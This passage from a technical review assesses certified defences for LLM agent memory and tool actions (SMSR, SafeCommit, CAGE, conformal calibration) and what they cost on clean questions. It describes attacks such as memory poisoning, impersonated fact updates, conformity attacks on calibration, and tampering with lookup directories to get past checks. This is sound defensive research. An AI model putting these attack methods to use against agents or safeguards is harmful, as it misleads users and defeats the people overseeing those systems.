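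The true state was always on the initial list in these tests, so β was zero. In a separate experiment, Akewar and Ranjan left the true state off the list in 10.1% of episodes, and the unsafe rate rose to 10.1%, below the bound of 15.1%. Real agents would have to build the list from messy text, and nobody has measured how often they would miss the true state.

The unsafe rate is a share of all episodes, including those in which the system did nothing. When SafeCommit could not make checks, it acted in 47.2% of episodes, and 2.5% of all episodes ended in an unsafe action. About 5.3% of the actions it took were unsafe, which is more than α. The certificate limits unsafe actions as a share of all cases, not of the actions the system approves.

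### When an attacker chooses the cases

Conformal calibration assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and an attacker can violate this assumption. To have the note sent to a false address, an attacker could plant several records describing the address as new and approved. The true state would then look less plausible, and its score might exceed the cut-off. The attacker could also use a deception that the system fails to list, which would raise β. The simulator tested neither possibility, because the same generator produced its calibration and test episodes.

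In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) measured the effect of such an attack on language models answering multiple-choice questions. They calibrated a cut-off so that the correct answer stayed on a list of plausible answers 90% of the time. When they then showed the models an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, the correct answer stayed on the list only 74% of the time, although the questions had not changed. False memories that support one another could plausibly have a similar effect.

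The attack did more damage when it targeted the tenth of questions on which the system was least confident, which an attacker could do without knowing the answers. For these questions, the share of lists with the correct answer fell from 92% to 52%. The overall share fell only from 90% to 86%, so an operator who monitored the average might not notice the attack.

Hu and Su also tested a rule that, like SafeCommit, acts only when the remaining possibilities agree. The system acted if only one answer was left and otherwise asked a person. On 12% of the questions where the invented conversation changed the system's first choice from right to wrong, the attacker's answer was the only one left, so the system acted on it. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested, the figure was 71%.

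Giving some calibration cases more weight does not help here. That method can sometimes correct for a change in the mix of questions, but only the text around the questions has changed, and the attacker can change it again after any correction. Recalibrating on attacked questions brought the average back to 90%, but the system then acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% before the attack. The defender also had to know the attack in advance.

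### An average can hide every attack

Even a correct conformal guarantee may offer little protection against rare attacks. Suppose attackers tamper with 1% of an agent's emails, both in the calibration cases and afterwards. If all these attacks succeed and nothing else goes wrong, 1% of emails are unsafe, well within a 5% limit.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found in tests of tool calls that a limit on the average error rate can hide successful attacks. With a 10% limit on errors across all fields, the overall error rate was 2.9% because harmless fields lowered the average, yet every attacked field that determined where an action was directed, such as a recipient or account, got through. The paper's method sets a separate cut-off for each kind of field and can calibrate on attacked fields alone, so that the limit does not depend on how common attacks are.

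The limit requires enough calibration examples of each kind. A 1% limit needs at least 99, but the calibration sets in the paper's tests had at most 22 fields for passwords and other credentials. The limit also requires new attacks to resemble the old ones. Rahman and colleagues show that if the cut-off stays fixed, the limit rises from α to α + TV, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. If attackers begin tampering with 20% of cases, TV can be 20%, so a 5% limit can become 25%. There may be no useful limit for the tampered cases themselves.

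SMSR's bound of 10.4% with one malicious entry applies to every question, including one the attacker has picked, because its probability comes from the defence's own random draws. SafeCommit's 5% is an average over cases that the attacker may influence, but it holds for any number of malicious entries. Fifty false records about the recipient do no harm if the true state stays on the list and a reliable directory shows that the records are false.

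For irreversible actions, an operator could make SafeCommit less dependent on calibration by keeping every listed state until a check rules it out. That would make α zero and leave only β. It would require more checks, although in the simulator, lowering α from 5% to 1% raised the average only from 0.55 to 0.68 checks per episode.

### Worst-case versions of conformal calibration

A conformal guarantee can hold against an attacker who can make only limited changes. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) obtains such a guarantee for images. It uses randomised smoothing to bound how far an alteration of a given size can move the true label's score, then adjusts the cut-off to allow for that movement, which makes the list of labels longer. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian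 and Xing, 2025) instead calibrates on attacked examples, and can keep the guarantee close to its target for a range of attack strengths.

The natural way to limit an attack on memory is again by the number of malicious entries. SafeCommit could score each state from 0 to 1 and average the score over all samples of 5 entries from a pool of 20. One malicious entry appears in a quarter of these samples, so it can change the average by at most 0.25. Raising the cut-off by 0.25 would keep a listed true state with 95% probability, whatever the malicious entry contained. This follows from the ablation argument of Levine and Feizi, but nobody has tested it in SafeCommit. The higher cut-off would also keep more false states.

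An attacker may be able to alter the calibration cases too, for example if the operator takes them from the agent's own logs. In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) divide the calibration cases into separate groups, much as RobustRAG divides passages. Each group produces a list of labels, and the final list contains the labels that appear on enough of these lists. One altered case affects only one group, so they can prove for an individual prediction that a given number of alterations cannot remove any label from the final list, but not that the correct label was on it to begin with.

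An operator must divide α among repeated actions, as with the repeated certificates that Mu and colleagues study. Keeping the total risk of ten actions at 5% requires α = 0.5% for each, and at least 199 calibration cases. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) presents a method for long sequences of decisions and tests it on sixteen sets of medical or mathematical questions in deliberately unfavourable orders. A standard conformal method exceeded its risk limit at least once on four of the sets, while the new method never did. Neither method acted at all on nine of the sets.

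### CAGE and unreliable tool results

SafeCommit relies on its checks, but a real lookup may return an old or mislabeled record. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, July 2026) certifies that an action is permitted even if a tool's result contains errors within stated limits.

In one example, an agent wants to approve a transaction. A tool returns a risk score of 0.46 and labels it as the result of a credit check. Company policy accepts scores up to 0.60 from a credit check, but only up to 0.52 from a sanctions screen. CAGE allows for one wrong label and an error of up to 0.10 in the score:

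- If only the score is wrong, it could be as high as 0.56, which is acceptable for a credit check.
- If only the label is wrong, 0.46 is acceptable for a sanctions screen.
- If both are wrong, the true result could be 0.56 from a sanctions screen, which is too high.

CAGE therefore refuses, although the action passes a separate test for each kind of error. The same happens for any score above 0.42 and up to 0.50. CAGE finds such cases by testing the worst possible score for each label that could be correct.

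If the policy exists as suitable program code, this proof needs no calibration cases and holds for any error within the limits, including one an attacker chose. Otherwise, Delattre and colleagues train a model to imitate the policy, and the certificate covers only that model's decisions. In one test on real transaction data, 8.2% of such a model's approvals violated the actual policy for some error within the limits.

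Delattre and colleagues also applied CAGE to French income ceilings for social housing, which vary by zone. In 1,773 simulated cases, the recorded data met the rules and passed the separate tests, but a wrong zone combined with a small error in the numbers would have made the applicant ineligible. Checking only the recorded data approved all of these cases, while CAGE approved none. As with SMSR's tags, this result confirms that the program follows its rule.

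The limits on errors are the weak point. For transaction scores, data about ten seconds old could differ from the current value by more than 0.10 in over 5% of cases. Invented results can be much further off. When a tool returned a made-up score 0.40 away from the true one, CAGE approved the unsafe action 28% of the time, and it always did so when the score was further off.

CAGE is also of little use for checking memory, because a false limit of $50,000 in place of $5,000 is a large error and free text has no short list of possible labels. CAGE is better suited to structured lookups such as SafeCommit's directory check. But an attacker who controlled the directory could defeat both systems by making it confirm the false recipient. SafeCommit would then eliminate the true state, and CAGE's guarantee would not cover an invented record.

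## What the defences cost when nobody is attacking

SafeCommit and CAGE prevent harm by holding back in uncertain cases, and SMSR prevents false answers partly by returning "I don't know". This caution applies to every question, including the great majority that no attacker has tampered with. Its drawbacks include lost answers, extra computing, and slower memory updates when facts really have changed.

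### One answer in twenty

Sharma reports that the undefended agent answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly. Tags alone left this figure unchanged, but adding random sampling and the vote lowered it to 85%. He attributes the five-point drop to the sampling, because each run reads only part of what the agent retrieved.

The evidence for the size of this loss is thin. The paper reports 80 clean trials over four settings: no defence, a heuristic filter, tags alone, and tags with sampling. If the trials were split evenly, each setting had 20 questions, and the loss is one correct answer, from 18 to 17. By a rough calculation, this is compatible with anything from a loss of about 25 percentage points to a gain of 15. Detecting a true fall from 90% to 85% with reasonable reliability would take almost 700 questions per setting.

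These trials also appear to come from the smaller store, which has ten genuine entries. SMSR's headline attack success rate of 8.0% comes from the larger store, which has 20, but the paper does not report clean accuracy there. This matters because a larger pool dilutes true entries as well as false ones.

### Why a lone true memory fares like a lone false one

SMSR draws entries without using their content, so whether an entry is true doesn't affect its chance of being drawn. The same formula limits the influence of true and false entries.

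Suppose the model answers correctly whenever it reads an entry containing the answer, and otherwise says it does not know. Without an attacker, the only labels are "correct" and "neither", so the right answer needs three votes out of five. With five runs of five entries from a pool of 20, a fact that the agent stored once appears in at least three runs 10.4% of the time, the same figure the certificate gives for one malicious entry. The table, calculated here from Sharma's formula, shows how often the right answer wins with five runs of five entries.

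| Entries that contain the answer | Pool of 10 | Pool of 20 | Pool of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 92.4% | 40.2% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 68.4% | 9.8% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 94.7% | 28.2% |

Keeping the bound below 10% against three malicious entries requires a pool of 57 entries. In a pool of that size, the answer wins more than half the time only if at least eight entries contain it. But an undefended agent that read the five closest matches would find a single record containing the answer whenever that record ranked among the five.

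Increasing the number of runs from five to eleven lowers the chance that a fact stored once wins in a pool of 20 from 10.4% to 3.4%, and does the same for a false entry stored once. Counting votes more generously would not distinguish true entries from false ones either. If SMSR ignored every run labelled "neither", much as RobustRAG discards "I don't know", a true record stored once would win whenever at least one run drew it, which happens 76% of the time with five runs. A false record stored once would win equally often if the subject had no genuine entries.

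To do better, a defence needs other information about each entry. It could use the entry's origin, but Karunanidhi found that a strong preference for trusted sources can stop the agent from retrieving correct memories from untrusted ones. A defence could also test how each memory affects the answer. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) has the model answer without any memory, then with one candidate memory, then with an altered version of that memory. The method keeps the memory only if it improves the answer and works at least as well as the altered version. It succeeded on 81.6% of 87 questions about long conversations and rejected 99% of the harmful memories.

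This selection can keep a single useful record because it doesn't rely on a majority vote. But the method scores each trial answer against the known correct answer, and in the experiments it also used labels that marked some memories as harmful. A working agent would have neither the correct answers nor the labels. With 20 candidates, the method would also need about 42 model calls per question.

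### How the agent could still reach 85%

If each answer in the ten-entry store appeared in only one entry and the model knew nothing else about the subject, SMSR should have answered about half of the clean questions correctly. The chance of 17 or more correct answers out of 20 would then be about one in 800. So at least one of those assumptions was probably false.

Each answer may have appeared in more than one entry. If two entries contained each answer, the expected accuracy would be 92%, close to the reported figure. But Sharma tested 15 subjects, and ten entries are too few to give each subject its own, so either some entries covered several subjects or the store lacked some of the answers.

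The model may also have known or guessed some answers. Although Nexora's policies are invented, Sharma attributes the attack's low success on the question about approved vendors to the model's own knowledge. A model could guess sensible rules for the personal use of laptops much more easily than a spending limit of exactly $5,000.

The paper reports that runs without a malicious entry often end in some version of "I don't know", as the formula predicts for facts stored once. It does not report how many entries contain each answer, which questions the clean trials used, how often the model was right without memory, or how many answers were correct during an attack.

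### Facts that a user mentions once

Unlike a company policy, a personal fact may not come up in many conversations. Suppose a user once tells her assistant that she is allergic to penicillin, and months later asks whether she can take a new prescription. The assistant retrieves 20 memories about her health, one of which mentions the allergy. Under SMSR, there is only a 10.4% chance that most runs include that memory. Otherwise, the assistant would probably return a reply from a run that didn't include it. That reply might be a refusal, which would be inconvenient, or a confident "yes", which could be dangerous.

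She could mention the allergy again each time it comes up. With three entries, the right answer would win 68% of the time, but memory was meant to save her from repeating herself. The duplicate detection that Sharma suggests as a limit on attackers might also reject her repeats before they are stored.

With a smaller memory, the agent would overlook fewer such facts, but it would also lose protection. With five entries or fewer, every run reads the whole memory, so the agent overlooks nothing, but a single false entry contaminates every run.

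### When the facts really change

A legitimate update starts out as a minority of the relevant entries in memory. Suppose the finance chief raises the spending limit from $5,000 to $8,000, and the memory contains three entries with the old limit and one with the new. Assume that the model always prefers the newer figure when it reads both, and that the judge can tell the two apart. An agent that read all four entries would always answer $8,000. With SMSR and a pool of 20, by this report's calculation, the new limit gets a majority only 10.4% of the time, the old limit gets one 44% of the time, and neither does in the remaining 46%.

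The agent would answer with the new limit 68% of the time once three entries mentioned it. The delay until then is part of the protection, because if one true update could change the agent's answer at once, so could one false update written in the same words. SMSR also assumes that memory only grows, so the old entries keep affecting the answer until staff remove them.

Other defences face a similar conflict. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*, point out that an agent must save changed facts to memory but not attacks, so no fixed rule for all inputs can handle both. They tested systems that decide what to store and which records to pass to the answering model. An answer counted only if it was correct and the selected records included all the evidence it needed, up to date and free of attacks. The table gives the percentage of answers that met this standard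 when the small model Qwen3-4B managed the memory.

| Memory system | Ordinary questions | Changed facts | Questions under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained manager | 40.6% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Mem0 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| A-Mem | 50.3% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Manager trained on changes and attacks | 57.3% | 28.5% | 34.0% |

A-Mem, which keeps a note of everything, did well on ordinary questions but selected a poisoned record for every question under attack. A-MemGuard raised the score under attack from 5.0% to 21.3% but lowered the score on ordinary questions from 40.6% to 33.3%, because it also discarded valid records that looked inconsistent. Training on both kinds of input improved all three scores, though the trained manager still failed on most changed facts and most attacks.

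Measuring accuracy alone would have missed some of these failures. Mem0 answered 48.6% of the questions about changed facts correctly, but in most of those cases it had not selected the right records and could just as easily have been wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also compared genuine changes with impersonations. In 78 cases, a user reported a change in their own life, such as a move to another city. In the matching attacks, the same claim arrived in a tool's output or a third party's message, worded as if the user had written it. The untrained manager led to the new value in 29.5% of the genuine cases and selected the impostor's record in 60.3% of the attacks. The figures were 50.0% and 82.1% for A-MemGuard, and 70.5% and 75.6% for the trained manager. A-MemGuard and the trained manager both followed more real changes than the untrained manager, but also more false ones.

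The manager had the source of each record, so it had the information to tell the two apart. A program outside the model, such as Louck's monitor, would apply the source label consistently, but it would also treat a genuine change as untrusted if the user had forwarded it in somebody else's email.

### Model calls, tokens and waiting time

SMSR makes ten model calls for each question, five to the agent and five to the judge, compared with one for an undefended agent. Sharma estimates that the response takes about twice as long if the five runs happen in parallel, because the judge has to wait for the answers. Checking a tag takes less than a millionth of a second.

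Stronger certificates need more calls. Seven runs take 14 calls, and the 19 runs needed to keep the risk over ten questions below 10% take 38. Against two malicious entries in a pool of 20, getting the bound for a single question below 10% takes about 300 calls. The agent could save some calls by stopping as soon as three of five runs have the same label, since the remaining runs could not change the majority. It would then need 3.8 runs on average for a fact stored once in a pool of 20, but it would have to make some of them one after another, which increases the waiting time.

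Sharma's prices are inconsistent. He puts the ten calls at roughly $0.001 with Claude Haiku 4.5, but also says that about 3,160 calls cost about $2, or about $0.006 for ten. Either amount is small compared with the cost of a mistaken purchase order, but the difference would matter to a public service that gets millions of questions a day.

Call counts are also an imperfect measure of cost, because some calls are much longer than others. One defence that Bhowmik tested makes ten extra calls per question but adds only 3.0% to the tokens the agent processes, because each call contains a single short memory and the agent already uses many tokens deciding what to store. SMSR's calls are longer, since they include five entries or a full reply. Sharma reports no token counts, so an operator cannot tell from the tenfold increase in calls how much the total bill would rise.

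In tests by Zhao and colleagues, A-MemGuard made about three model calls and took 0.84 seconds for each message in a conversation. The trained manager made 1.3 calls and took 0.39 seconds. These times exclude the time taken by the model that writes the answers.

### Four defences on ordinary conversations

*The Price of Safety* is the most careful measurement of how memory defences affect an agent that is not under attack, although none of the four defences in it is certified. Bhowmik had an agent read the first 150 messages of five long conversations, store memories from them and answer 255 questions. He kept the model, memory system and judge the same throughout and ran each setting three times. The table gives the results relative to an agent with no defence. Accuracy covers only the 200 questions that could be answered from the conversations.

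| Defence | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens | Genuine material removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for known attack phrases | +0.7 points | 0% | none |
| Block messages not from the user | +0.8 points | 0% | none |
| Model checks each new message | +4.7 points | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| Model checks each retrieved memory | +0.6 points | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
| All four together | +4.7 points | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories |

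No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but this does not show that there was no loss. The 95% interval for the check on retrieved memories runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8, so a loss of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The first two defences never removed anything, so their small gains are noise. The second could not have removed anything, because every message in these conversations counted as coming from the user. These results therefore do not show whether it would harm the performance of an agent that also reads email and web pages.

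The intervals understate the uncertainty because they account for the choice of questions but only partly for differences in what the agent stored in memory. In one conversation, accuracy rose by nine points under the defence that did nothing. The check on new messages showed a 4.7-point gain with an interval of 0.4 to 9.1, which excludes zero, but Bhowmik does not count the gain as a benefit. Blocking a single message changed what the agent stored from later ones, so the comparison was between two different memories. A five-point change in SMSR's clean accuracy, measured on perhaps 20 questions, could have a similar cause.

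Accuracy also did not show how often the agent lost genuine information. The check on retrieved memories withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of the questions. An annotator who did not know the outcomes reviewed 50 of these removals, and Bhowmik decided four unclear cases. Only two removals had any justification in the text. Of the other 48, 26 removed a memory relevant to the question, but the answer changed from right to wrong in only three of those 26. The checking model received each memory without the question or the original message, and often rejected the same memory again for later questions.

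The agent tolerated these losses partly because they were rare. SMSR withholds 15 of 20 candidates from every run, so its effect can't be inferred from the lack of a detectable loss here.

### A loss that came mostly from the wrong model

An earlier version of Bhowmik's study reported that the check on retrieved memories lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but the defended agent answered with GPT-4o-mini while the undefended agent used a Gemini model. Bhowmik later ran GPT-4o-mini with no defence and found that changing the model accounted for 2.9 of those points. The remaining 1.5 points could have been chance, and the loss disappeared when Bhowmik used the same model throughout.

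Similar mistakes can make memory look better than it is. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) describes a test in which memory seemed to improve accuracy by 37 points. The researchers had corrected the program that extracts the chosen option from each answer, but had used the corrected version for only one group of trials. When they used the same program for both groups, the gain was one point. In their earlier comparisons, the system had saved memories but never read them, so both groups had run without memory.

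### Other measurements of clean accuracy

A broader comparison, *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), also found small losses for most uncertified defences. It tested twelve defences with ten models on 1,227 cases. Clean accuracy was 94.4% with no defence and about 93% to 94% with eleven of the twelve, including SmoothLLM and Erase-and-Check, which test altered copies of a text. The twelfth, a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, lowered clean accuracy to 61.3% and reduced the success rate of attacks only from 62.6% to 58.6%. A version adapted to the benchmark kept clean accuracy at 93.2% and halved the success rate of attacks, so the loss of accuracy depended heavily on how the filter was set up.

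*MutMem* (2026), which describes a memory with cryptographic control over changes, shows why a defence's benefits are easier to establish than its drawbacks. In a test with 100 questions, an attack lowered accuracy from 71% to 40%, and one of the defences raised it back to 65%. That 25-point gain is far too large to be chance. Without an attack, the same defence turned seven right answers into wrong ones and four wrong answers into right ones. The test is too small to show whether this net loss of three points is real or due to chance.

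### Refusing to act

When nobody is attacking, the main drawback of defences for agents that take actions is that some tasks are left undone. In the simulator that Akewar and Ranjan used, SafeCommit without any checks declined to act in 52.8% of episodes and completed 44.7% of tasks. An agent that acted on the most likely state completed 58.8%, but all its other actions were unsafe. Allowing SafeCommit one check raised its completion rate to 95.1%. Allowing up to two raised it to 97.4%, and SafeCommit then always found an action it could approve.

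Checks made the agent more useful by giving it new evidence, while the certificate's rule for approving an action stayed the same. A simpler rule, which refused whenever two explanations seemed about equally plausible, worked much worse. It declined in 32.7% of episodes, completed 48.1% of tasks and still acted unsafely in 19.2%.

Real checks will be less reliable than the simulator's. They also take time, and some need a person. SMSR has no checking step. When most runs find nothing, it returns one of the replies stating that nothing was found. It could instead look up the spending limit in the company's policy register, or ask the user about allergies before giving advice. Nobody has tested this addition, and its safety would depend on the source the agent consulted.

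### What a fair test would measure

A fair test of a certified memory would measure clean accuracy with the same pool size, sample size and number of runs as the certificate. Trials with and without the defence should be otherwise identical, and testers should check the logs to confirm that the defence ran. Because sampling is random, each question needs several repetitions.

The most important step would be to sort the questions by how many stored entries contain the answer, because an overall figure such as 85% could combine near-perfect results on facts the agent stored five times with very poor results on facts it stored once. The questions should concern private facts, and the researchers should first test the model without memory to exclude questions whose answers it can guess.

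A test should score separately how the agent handles changed facts. It should report the share of genuine updates the agent follows alongside the share of impersonated updates it follows, as the test by Zhao and colleagues does. It should also distinguish wrong answers from refusals and count correct answers during an attack. Measures of overhead should include tokens and waiting time as well as model calls.

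Some of the errors that defences cause when nobody is attacking have a provable limit. Deshmukh and Das prove one for part of MemShield's false alarms. For SMSR, the table of pool sizes above gives a lower limit on correct answers for questions with a known number of supporting entries. This limit assumes that the model answers correctly whenever it reads a supporting entry and that the judge labels the replies correctly.

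Measuring a small drop in accuracy would take hundreds of questions, but the drop for facts stored only once should be easy to see. In a pool of 20, the formula predicts SMSR will answer about two out of 20 such questions, while an undefended agent that finds the right record each time would answer nearly all of them.
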